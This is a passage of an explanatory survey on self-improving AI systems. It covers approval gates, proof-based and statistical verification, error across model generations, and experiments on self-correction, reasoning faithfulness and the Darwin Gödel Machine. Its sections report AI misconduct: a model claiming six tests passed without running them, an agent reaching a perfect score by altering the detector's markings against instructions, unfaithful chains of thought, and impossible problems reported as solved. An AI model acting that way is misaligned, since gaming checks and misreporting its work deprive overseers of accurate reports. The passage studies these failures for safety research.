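Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the late successes that the updates destroyed. This works if the longer limit is long enough and someone has kept the earlier versions for comparison. They do not settle how fast the decline could be if the proposing system adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

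A more lenient approval rule allows decline even when the test is perfect. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier work by Feng and others on automatic updates to medical prediction models. If each update may be slightly worse than the version it replaces, many small losses can add up, an effect known as bio-creep. With an allowance of one percentage point, twenty approved updates could lower accuracy by twenty points. Requiring a strict improvement every time prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the decline in the table, where every update strictly improved the measured score.

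### Gates that accept only proofs

A gate can avoid all false approvals by accepting a candidate only with a proof that it is an improvement. The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a gate of this kind. It has a program for dealing with its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the rewards it is meant to maximise. Before any rewrite, even one that replaces the proof searcher, the machine must prove that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

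If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for better rewrites. So before adopting a rewrite, it must prove both that the rewrite brings a gain and that waiting for a better one isn't worth more. This makes the proofs harder to find but prevents the machine from taking the first small gain available.

An approval gate that requires proofs is sound if its axioms are true, but a theory can't prove this about itself. The gate is also never complete. Schmidhuber states that his Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power.

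An example with the simple score from before shows how this happens. Let T be the theory in which the gate checks proofs. Suppose the current program p searches through all proofs in T for a proof of 0=1, and outputs 1 if it finds one. The candidate q outputs 1 immediately. If T is consistent, p searches forever and scores 0, so q is a real improvement. But to prove that q is an improvement, T would have to prove that p never finds a proof of 0=1, which means proving its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, so the gate has to reject q.

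Stronger axioms would let the gate approve this q, but it would still miss other improvements. Moser and colleagues show that every gate that checks proofs in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many. A computer can go through every possible proof and list all the pairs of programs that the gate would approve. But no computer can list exactly the pairs in which the second program improves on the first, because that would require identifying the programs that never output 1. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could complete the computer's list by adding them by hand, which is impossible.

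Schmidhuber argues that this limitation shouldn't worry us, since humans can't do much about an improvement that nobody can prove either. But engineers regularly adopt unproven changes because they worked in tests, and most of them turn out well. For learning systems, a practical difficulty arises before this limitation matters. Hardly anyone can write down a correct formal description of the environment or find a proof about a large network, so practical systems use benchmarks instead of proofs.

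### Limited risk with unlimited benefit

A gate that relies on tests also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose it approves 90% of improvements and 1% of other changes, but only one proposed change in a hundred is an improvement. Out of 10,000 proposals, it approves 90 of the 100 improvements and 99 of the 9,900 other changes, so more than half of its approvals are mistakes.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, asks what happens to such a gate over a very long series of changes. Let fₙ be the probability that the gate approves the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it approves the change if it is safe. The paper requires two things:

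- **Bounded risk.** The sum f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite.
- **Unbounded benefit.** The sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so the gate never effectively stops approving safe changes.

Rejecting everything meets only the requirement on risk, and approving everything meets only the one on benefit. To limit the total risk, the gate has to become stricter over time, and it then also rejects more safe changes. The paper expresses this as an inequality:

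tₙ ≤ C · fₙ^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and C and β depend on how similar safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 apart. One valid choice is then C ≈ 2.72 and β = 2/3. If the gate's false approval rate falls as 1/n², then tₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than ten, so the expected number of safe changes the gate approves is below ten, however long it runs.

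The result is less drastic over a fixed number of steps. Over a million steps, for example, a total risk of 1 means that the gate would approve one unsafe change on average if all million proposals were unsafe. Spreading that risk evenly allows a false approval rate of one in a million. The gate must then set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, or 3.75 above the average safe change. Only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high, so the best possible gate of this type approves about 87 changes even if all million are safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies safety mathematically, assuming that such a gate approves half of all safe changes.

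The claim about infinite series has an exception. If the false approval rate falls very slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite but the inequality no longer implies that the benefit is finite, so the best possible gate may meet both requirements. The ceiling of 87 still holds, because it depends only on the total risk over the million steps.

### How much of the ceiling is real

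The paper's verifying gate starts from a set of network weights known to be safe by some margin, and a bound on how much behaviour can change per unit change in the weights. Dividing the margin by the bound gives a distance from the starting weights within which every change is safe. The gate approves a change if the new weights lie within that distance.

Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small, old language model with 124 million parameters, by changing only 147,456 added parameters. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after some initial training. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and the estimated approval rate was 35%. However, the bound on behaviour was not proven. It was estimated from 100 random probes and multiplied by five for caution. Of 100 random changes outside the permitted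 distance, 92 were also safe, so the test hardly challenged the gate. A limit on perplexity is also far from what people mean by the safety of a capable agent, which might predict text well while sabotaging its successor.

The figure of 500,000 is also hard to interpret as progress, because the gate checks whether a change is safe, not whether it is useful. All the approved versions would also lie within the same small distance of the starting point, unless someone established a new safe starting point and measured its margin.

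The paper's contrast between classifying and verifying is less fundamental than it looks, because distance from the starting weights is a number that a classifier could use too. The theorem assumes that any group of changes containing some safe ones also contains some unsafe ones. That is false inside the permitted distance, where every change is safe. The important difference is whether a gate can use a region known to contain no unsafe changes, and a proof is one way to find such a region.

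The ceiling also applies only if the gate learns a fixed amount about each change. If the gate can measure each change repeatedly with independent errors, averaging 36 measurements increases the separation between the two bell curves from 1 to 6 standard deviations. The gate can then approve about 89% of safe changes while still approving only one in a million unsafe ones.

Wu and colleagues build a gate along these lines, a statistical version of the Gödel machine that replaces the proof with a test on new data. Each candidate gets a smaller allowance for error than the one before. For a total allowance of 5%, the kth candidate gets 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5% for the first and about 0.8% for the second. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, so if each test is valid, the gate has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

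The evidence needed for later candidates grows slowly. Suppose a change improves accuracy by two percentage points and the gate should accept it with 90% probability. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 59,000 examples are enough for the first candidate and about 249,000 for the millionth. The gate can therefore keep accepting improvements with bounded total risk, as long as someone can keep paying for test data and improvements of this size keep coming.

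Testing of this kind does prevent some ordinary mistakes. Wu and colleagues simulated a program that adjusts a method of numerical integration over 40 rounds. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement.

This shows that the discouraging numbers come from assuming that safe and unsafe changes are always equally hard to tell apart, but it doesn't refute the inequality in Scrivens. The assumption is reasonable when the problem isn't noise. If a change makes a model dangerous only in situations that the test never includes, a quarter of a million examples won't distinguish it from a safe change any better than a hundred would. The guarantee in Wu and colleagues likewise covers only a declared score on a declared source of examples, and it requires that candidates can't alter the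 testing software.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Approving a system's current version gives little assurance about the versions it later rewrites itself into. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. For certain rules that make some safe programs unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status when rewritten" rather than to safety itself.

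Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check any particular machine exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a check may take too long to be feasible, as it does for chess. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also implies that no single algorithm can settle the question for finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI as the checker doesn't help, because a system able to audit a general intelligence would itself be a general intelligence and would need an auditor.

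The paper's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified for the future doesn't follow, because a problem with no general method of solution can still have easy instances. The motor with the 12-volt filter is one, since a single short proof covers all later versions of the system as long as it can't alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. The undecidability matters more for properties that no fixed component can enforce, such as whether a system's advice is honest.

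### Errors over many generations

Without a proof that covers all later versions, each new generation brings some risk. Suppose each one keeps the properties people care about with probability 99%, independently of the others. The probability that the first 20 generations all do so is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and for 100 generations it is about 37%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made the same point using an alignment method that starts at 99.9% accuracy and falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

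These errors are probably not independent, since successive models often share training data and methods, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists as a source of correlated errors in AI-produced research. But independence isn't an especially optimistic assumption in this calculation. If each of 20 generations is 99% reliable, the probability that none fails is between 80% and 99%, however their errors are related. It is 80% if no two failures ever occur together, and 99% if the generations all fail together or not at all. Shared errors can thus make an unbroken run of successes more likely, but they make the outcome after a failure worse, because later generations are less likely to notice it.

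The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a fault. If each generation instead has a 1% chance of introducing a fault into a sound system and a 50% chance of removing an existing one, the share of faulty generations levels off at about 2%. Repair on this scale requires comparing each system with a standard that stays the same. Comparing a successor only with its immediate predecessor provides no grounds for rejecting a fault it inherited.

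If faults are permanent and independent, a 99% chance of getting through 20 generations without a fault requires each generation to be about 99.95% reliable. Even with no failures at all, it would take about 6,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%. Each trial would have to be a replacement of one model by the next, rather than a test question, and no developer has anything close to 6,000 replacements to learn from.

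## Experiments on models that check their own reasoning

Examples of a model checking its own answers are much easier to collect than examples of one model replacing another. Researchers have studied models that reread what they wrote and models that build on their earlier output. These experiments can be done without formal theory, using only tasks with known answers, which let researchers tell when a model relied on itself too much or too little.

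### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) was designed to distinguish these explanations. It places the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a conversation. The model then either continues from a mistake that appears to be its own or replies to a user who made it.

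Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors that another model had inserted into the solutions, and 448 maths problems with real errors made by language models. The score was the share of cases in which the model ended with the right answer.

| Where the mistake was | Trivial questions | School maths, inserted errors | Maths, genuine errors |
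|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In the user's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of a model's recovery rate for errors in its own turn to its recovery rate for errors in the user's turn. For example, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recovered from only 1.9% of the school maths errors in its own turn but 65.2% of those in the user's, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot over all models and datasets was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

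The mistake and the question are the same in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. It also isn't clear that the model favours itself, because a model continuing its own turn can stop, as one did after "The answer is 3", whereas a model replying to a user has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

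### What closes the gap

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the error, so the models were already able to correct it.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, at least half of the examples contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, the median example contained 30 such words in one dataset and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%, although over 98% of the examples weren't about maths.

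Tsui also intervened inside the network, which represents each token as a long list of numbers. He calculated the average difference between the lists for the model's mistakes and those for the user's. Subtracting a multiple of that difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed its "own" mistake raised its success rate on the school maths from 2% to 26%. Subtracting a random list of the same size left it at 2%. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the lists in the direction of that difference, so it probably works in some other way.

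Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. One that Tsui tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 92% of the school maths errors in its own turn and 89% of those in the user's. The large gap in the other models therefore seems to come from training on polished examples, and other training can remove it.

### Mistakes the model really made

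Inserted mistakes are often ones the model would never have made. To test more realistic cases, Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of these successes may have come from solving the problem again without noticing the error. Presenting the text as the user's evidently doesn't help much when whatever caused the mistake also stops the model from seeing it.

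*RiddleBench* (2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's reasoning. The paper attributes this gap to the model's bias towards confirming its own work. But the two sets of flawed reasoning were different, and a model's own failures are mostly on puzzles it finds hard, so a model with no bias could produce the same gap.

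In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking a model to rate the same work in different contexts. They tested ten models, including GPT-5. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10, and the software's tests showed which patches worked. When a model rated its patch in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's turn, a working patch had about a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. The chance fell to 92% when the patch was in one of the model's own earlier turns, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

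Among GPT-5's patches, ratings rose mainly for the faulty ones. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias. So training in long reasoning may help a model recover from an obvious inserted error without making it rate its own finished work fairly. Having the model rate the work in a new conversation is an easy remedy, at least for the part of the bias caused by where the work appears.

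This bias differs from a model's preference for its own text over someone else's. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and others, which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this recognition was linked to preferring it. That preference may be justified, because a strong model's text may be better, but giving the same faulty patch a higher rating can't be justified.

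### When checking makes things worse

A model can also reject something correct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and others, who found that models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

Something similar still happens on some tasks. *ELAIPBench* (2025), which tests whether models understand research papers about AI, examined 30 wrong answers by hand and attributed over half to "harmful verification", in which the model reached the right answer but then rejected it while rechecking. Because the sample included only cases where the final answers were wrong, it can't show how often rechecking corrected a mistake.

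Models can also correct errors that they fail to detect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 maths problems each. A Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them when it revised its work, presumably because some second attempts succeed even when the model hasn't found the error. All three models did worse when they were told where the error was.

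Li also reports as a paradox that the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. That is plausible, but DeepSeek got 94% of the problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five. Three more corrections would have raised its rate to about that of GPT-3.5.

### Building on an earlier mistake

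A mistake that survives its first check becomes a premise for later steps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied this in a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, working on competition maths. A stronger model, with some human checking, marked the first steps that prevented a correct answer. These errors often came early, and each step after them made sense given the ones just before it. For example, if a model misreads a 15% tax as 1.5% and then does every calculation correctly, checking each later line against the previous one will find nothing wrong.

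A model may fail to correct its reasoning even when warned of an error. In an experiment described in *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted prompts into a model's reasoning to signal that it contained an error. When the model reflected, it often changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in its later reasoning. *FoE* concludes that reasoning models correct very few of their own errors by reflecting.

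An error in the text doesn't always affect the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought for school maths problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in their reasoning, and explicitly corrected it in under 6%. They seem to have corrected for the error without writing the correction down, so a reader who saw only the text would think they had relied on the faulty line. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, explicitly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in this set and 81.9% of those in a set of harder problems.

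In all these experiments, the model could reread the earlier working in its input. The results are therefore only partial evidence about an agent that has a summary but no longer has the original reasoning. Such an agent can't notice a misread tax rate if the summary gives only the total.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Checking a chain of thought is most useful if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness without planting hints or errors. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", after removing pairs for which the same answer to both would be reasonable.

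One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, this time giving as its reason that places on different continents can't be meaningfully compared in this way. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

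The dataset contained 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and its answers to the question it did worse on followed that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
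| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It rose slightly when the researchers increased the thinking budget from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to give one.

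Some of these contradictions may arise because changing the order of the question changes which facts the model recalls, and it then reasons honestly from them. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the network's internal state already contained part of the bias before the reasoning began, though they regard this evidence as preliminary.

The low rates for the newer models are encouraging, but they don't prove that the reasoning is faithful. The test detects only contradictory answers to paired questions, so a model whose hidden reason leads to consistent answers will pass. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports further cases of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. In some of them, the chain of thought omitted an important part of the decision without giving a false reason for it.

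Each of Gemini's arguments about the salt flat and the river looks acceptable alone, so rereading one of them doesn't reveal the problem, which appears only when someone compares them. On hard maths problems, Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using an illogical step to reach a correct answer without admitting it. As with the software patches, the model could recognise the fault it hadn't reported. When shown the step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical.

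### Confidence as reasoning gets longer

If a model reasons for longer, its confidence should rise only as much as its accuracy does. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that long reasoning can instead make a model stick to its first guess. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning.

Their results mostly show the opposite. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning, while average stated confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The model was badly overconfident throughout, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to about 25.

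The main claim is based on a different measure, expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, so this error can't be smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy. For the longest reasoning, the paper reports a calibration error of 1.5 points and an overall difference of about 25 points, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Also, only 42% of the replies were usable, and those left out may have included replies that expressed doubt in words.

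Other studies disagree about the effect of longer reasoning, partly because they measure different things. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on a set of climate statements rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But the task was to guess how much confidence experts had expressed in each statement, so a model could overestimate their confidence without being too sure of its own guess.

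*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning, and found that the models became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned more. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for a Claude model from the lowest level of reasoning to the highest. Selecting only these questions is a good way to test whether a model becomes more confident in its mistakes, but it leaves out every question on which longer reasoning led to the right answer.

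Some results are more favourable. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) finds that longer reasoning reduces overconfidence on tasks with several correct solutions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1 is less accurate when its reasoning chains are longest, but also states lower confidence. The second result is a correlation, and hard questions probably cause both the long chains and the lower confidence.

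The results may disagree because reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer but not when it has to recall it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a factual question after a little thought. With more thought, but no new evidence except its own earlier guesses, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

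Hiremath and Hiremath also found that a larger Llama model was less overconfident than a smaller one when neither reasoned at length, and they cite Kadavath and others (2022) for the same pattern. None of these studies asked a model to predict how confident it would become, so they measure calibration rather than the self-trust that logical inductors have.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

Some current models can find a flaw and still give the wrong verdict. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and one that described something impossible, such as a beam still standing under a load that would collapse it. The models had to end every reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

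GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three. Skill at solving valid problems didn't fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 in a separate set of 25 valid ones (19 versus 16), but rejected far fewer of the impossible ones (seven versus 28).

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. A person reading the whole reply might find that helpful, but software that reads only the status would treat the impossible problem as solved.

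Part of the failure is therefore in reporting. When Yang and Wang let models label a problem "flawed" and asked them to explain why, three of the four models they retested rejected significantly more impossible problems. Three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. These flaws were in the questions, not in the models' own reasoning, and other AI models judged which replies had stated them. Still, a self-check can fail in the same way, because the model has to run the right test, interpret the result correctly and revise its verdict to match. Sonnet 5, for example, ran a test that exposed the flaw in 14 of the impossible problems but drew the wrong conclusion each time.

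### Training a model to verify its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. When they asked a model to write a mathematical proof in ordinary language and assess it in the same reply, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained a single model in four stages to both write and assess proofs well.

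1. An earlier model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503 taken from competitions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. Reinforcement learning trained a verifier to describe a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
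3. That reward has a loophole, since a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it describes. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on these scores. The verifier's reward then depended on the meta-verifier's rating as well.
4. The researchers trained a proof generator to write a proof and an assessment of it, with the verifier and meta-verifier supplying the reward.

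If the reply has the required format, the generator's reward is

0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the rating of its written assessment. Suppose the proof is fundamentally flawed, so s = 0. A generator that claims a perfect score gets nothing, but one that gives itself 0 and explains the flaw accurately gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore benefits from admitting a failure, but benefits far more from fixing it.

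The experts' scores in the first and third stages provide the outside standard. As the proofs became harder to judge, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. A proof with enough confirmed problems got the lowest score any run gave it, and a proof with none got a 1. This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

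For the hardest competition problems, the final model kept a pool of candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. It stopped when a proof passed every check or after 16 rounds of revision. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

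This is strong evidence that a model can learn to check its own work to a useful standard. The expert grading matters because repeated checks by one model aren't independent. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain kind of flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, the proof passes every time, and the automated labelling would have marked such proofs as correct during training.

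### What a Löbian failure would look like

The models in these experiments mostly accepted conclusions they should have rejected, or missed the kinds of errors in their own work that they were prone to make. Löb's theorem predicts a different failure, in which an agent that demands proof trusts its own earlier conclusions too little.

This is partly due to the choice of experiments, since a test that always contains a mistake can reveal too much trust but not too little. Yang and Wang did include valid problems, which models rarely rejected. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30 valid versions, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand.

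Models in *ELAIPBench* abandoned right answers because they made mistakes when rechecking their work. This is the closest thing to a lack of self-trust, but it doesn't resemble the Löbian obstacle either, because a proof-based agent's difficulty is that it has to recheck at all.

A better test would use an agent that has lost its proof of some statement P but still has a reliable record that a checker accepted it. The agent needs P for its next task. Its behaviour would be a real analogue of the obstacle if it met all of these conditions:

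- It uses P when it has the full proof in front of it.
- It won't use P on the strength of the record alone, even when repeating the proof is very expensive.
- Its refusal doesn't weaken as the record improves, for example after 10,000 entries without an error. If it does weaken, the agent is just being cautious.
- It accepts similar records from a weaker system that it can prove sound, but not from an equal or stronger one.

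The last condition is the most informative because ordinary caution would make an agent trust a more capable checker more, while an agent limited by Löb's theorem can approve only the weaker theories below its own on the descending ladder.

Another test would tell the agent to assume the principle it lacks, that whatever it concludes is true. A system to which Löb's theorem applies could then prove any statement. An ordinary chat model might also agree to more claims after this instruction, simply because it is suggestible. The experiment would therefore need a control in which the agent is told to assume that whatever some unrelated system concludes is true. Suggestibility could have a similar effect in both cases, but Löb's theorem would explain why the agent accepts any claim only in the first case.

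An agent whose rules allow it to act only on formal proofs should pass both tests. An ordinary language model probably would not, because it would need to have learned to demand a proof and disregard a good record, and its training text is full of people who rely on their notes.

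## Models that judge or build other models: experiments and laboratory records

The Löbian agent needs a proof because it has to approve its successor before seeing it reason. A developer, or an AI system vetting a successor, can build the new model, run it in a closed environment and check the results before putting it to use. Testing removes the need for a proof as long as mistakes during the test do no lasting harm. The value of the test then depends on the standard used to judge the results, which is most useful when it comes from outside the family of models being tested.

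### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. They point out that even a sensible change to an AI agent may not help. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one set-up but confuse it in another.

Each agent in the system is a Python program wrapped around a language model. The agents rewrite only the program, so the model's weights never change. The first agent can do little more than run commands and overwrite whole files.

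1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
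5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

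These gains partly carried over to conditions that the search had not used.

| Agent and test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The Polyglot run also shows why such checks matter, since picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, about seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both.

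Step 5 is much more lenient than the approval gates of the earlier theorems, which had to accept only improvements. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that were worse than their own parents, and a strict gate would have rejected both. Because the archive keeps the older agents and all of them run in isolation, a bad child wastes little more than computing time. A company replacing a model its customers depend on can less easily tolerate a version that is worse than the last.

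The system relies on one assumption about successors, that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by running a version in which the first agent made all the changes. That version's progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. The experiment supports trust in later versions, whereas a Löbian agent would have to derive that trust from the reflection schema.

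Doubts about SWE-bench have grown since then. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks, and noted that language models had probably seen the benchmark in training. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit confirming that leading models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

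Memorised answers can't easily explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first agent and the best one used the same underlying model. Faulty tests are a more serious concern, since a search that maximises the score may favour agents that pass because of flaws in the tests. The Polyglot results make it unlikely that such flaws explain most of the gain.

### A perfect score without the fix

In another experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to correct a fault in its agents. When given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool's supposed output without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. To detect the fault, they had the program mark real tool calls and checked whether the model imitated the marks in its own text.

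One agent scored 1.67 by getting better at spotting and removing the invented results. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes, but still had the fault. It had altered the marking that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to, so the detector found nothing.

The agents couldn't see the checking code, and the researchers report that gaming was more common when agents could see it. Hiding the code didn't prevent gaming, because some of the measurement code was inside the program that the agents were allowed to rewrite. The check from outside the system came from the researchers, who discovered the problem by reading the change recorded in the archive.

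Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that even the most sophisticated later systems need outside benchmarks and evaluation criteria designed by people to keep improving. One variant they describe, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, though only within limited periods. This might stop agents from exploiting a fixed test, but it makes scores from different periods harder to compare.

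### What the training data doesn't show

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the code around a model, and a person can read that code. A model can also influence a successor by writing its training data. A series of experiments shows that reading the data and removing anything objectionable can fail as a way to vet the successor.

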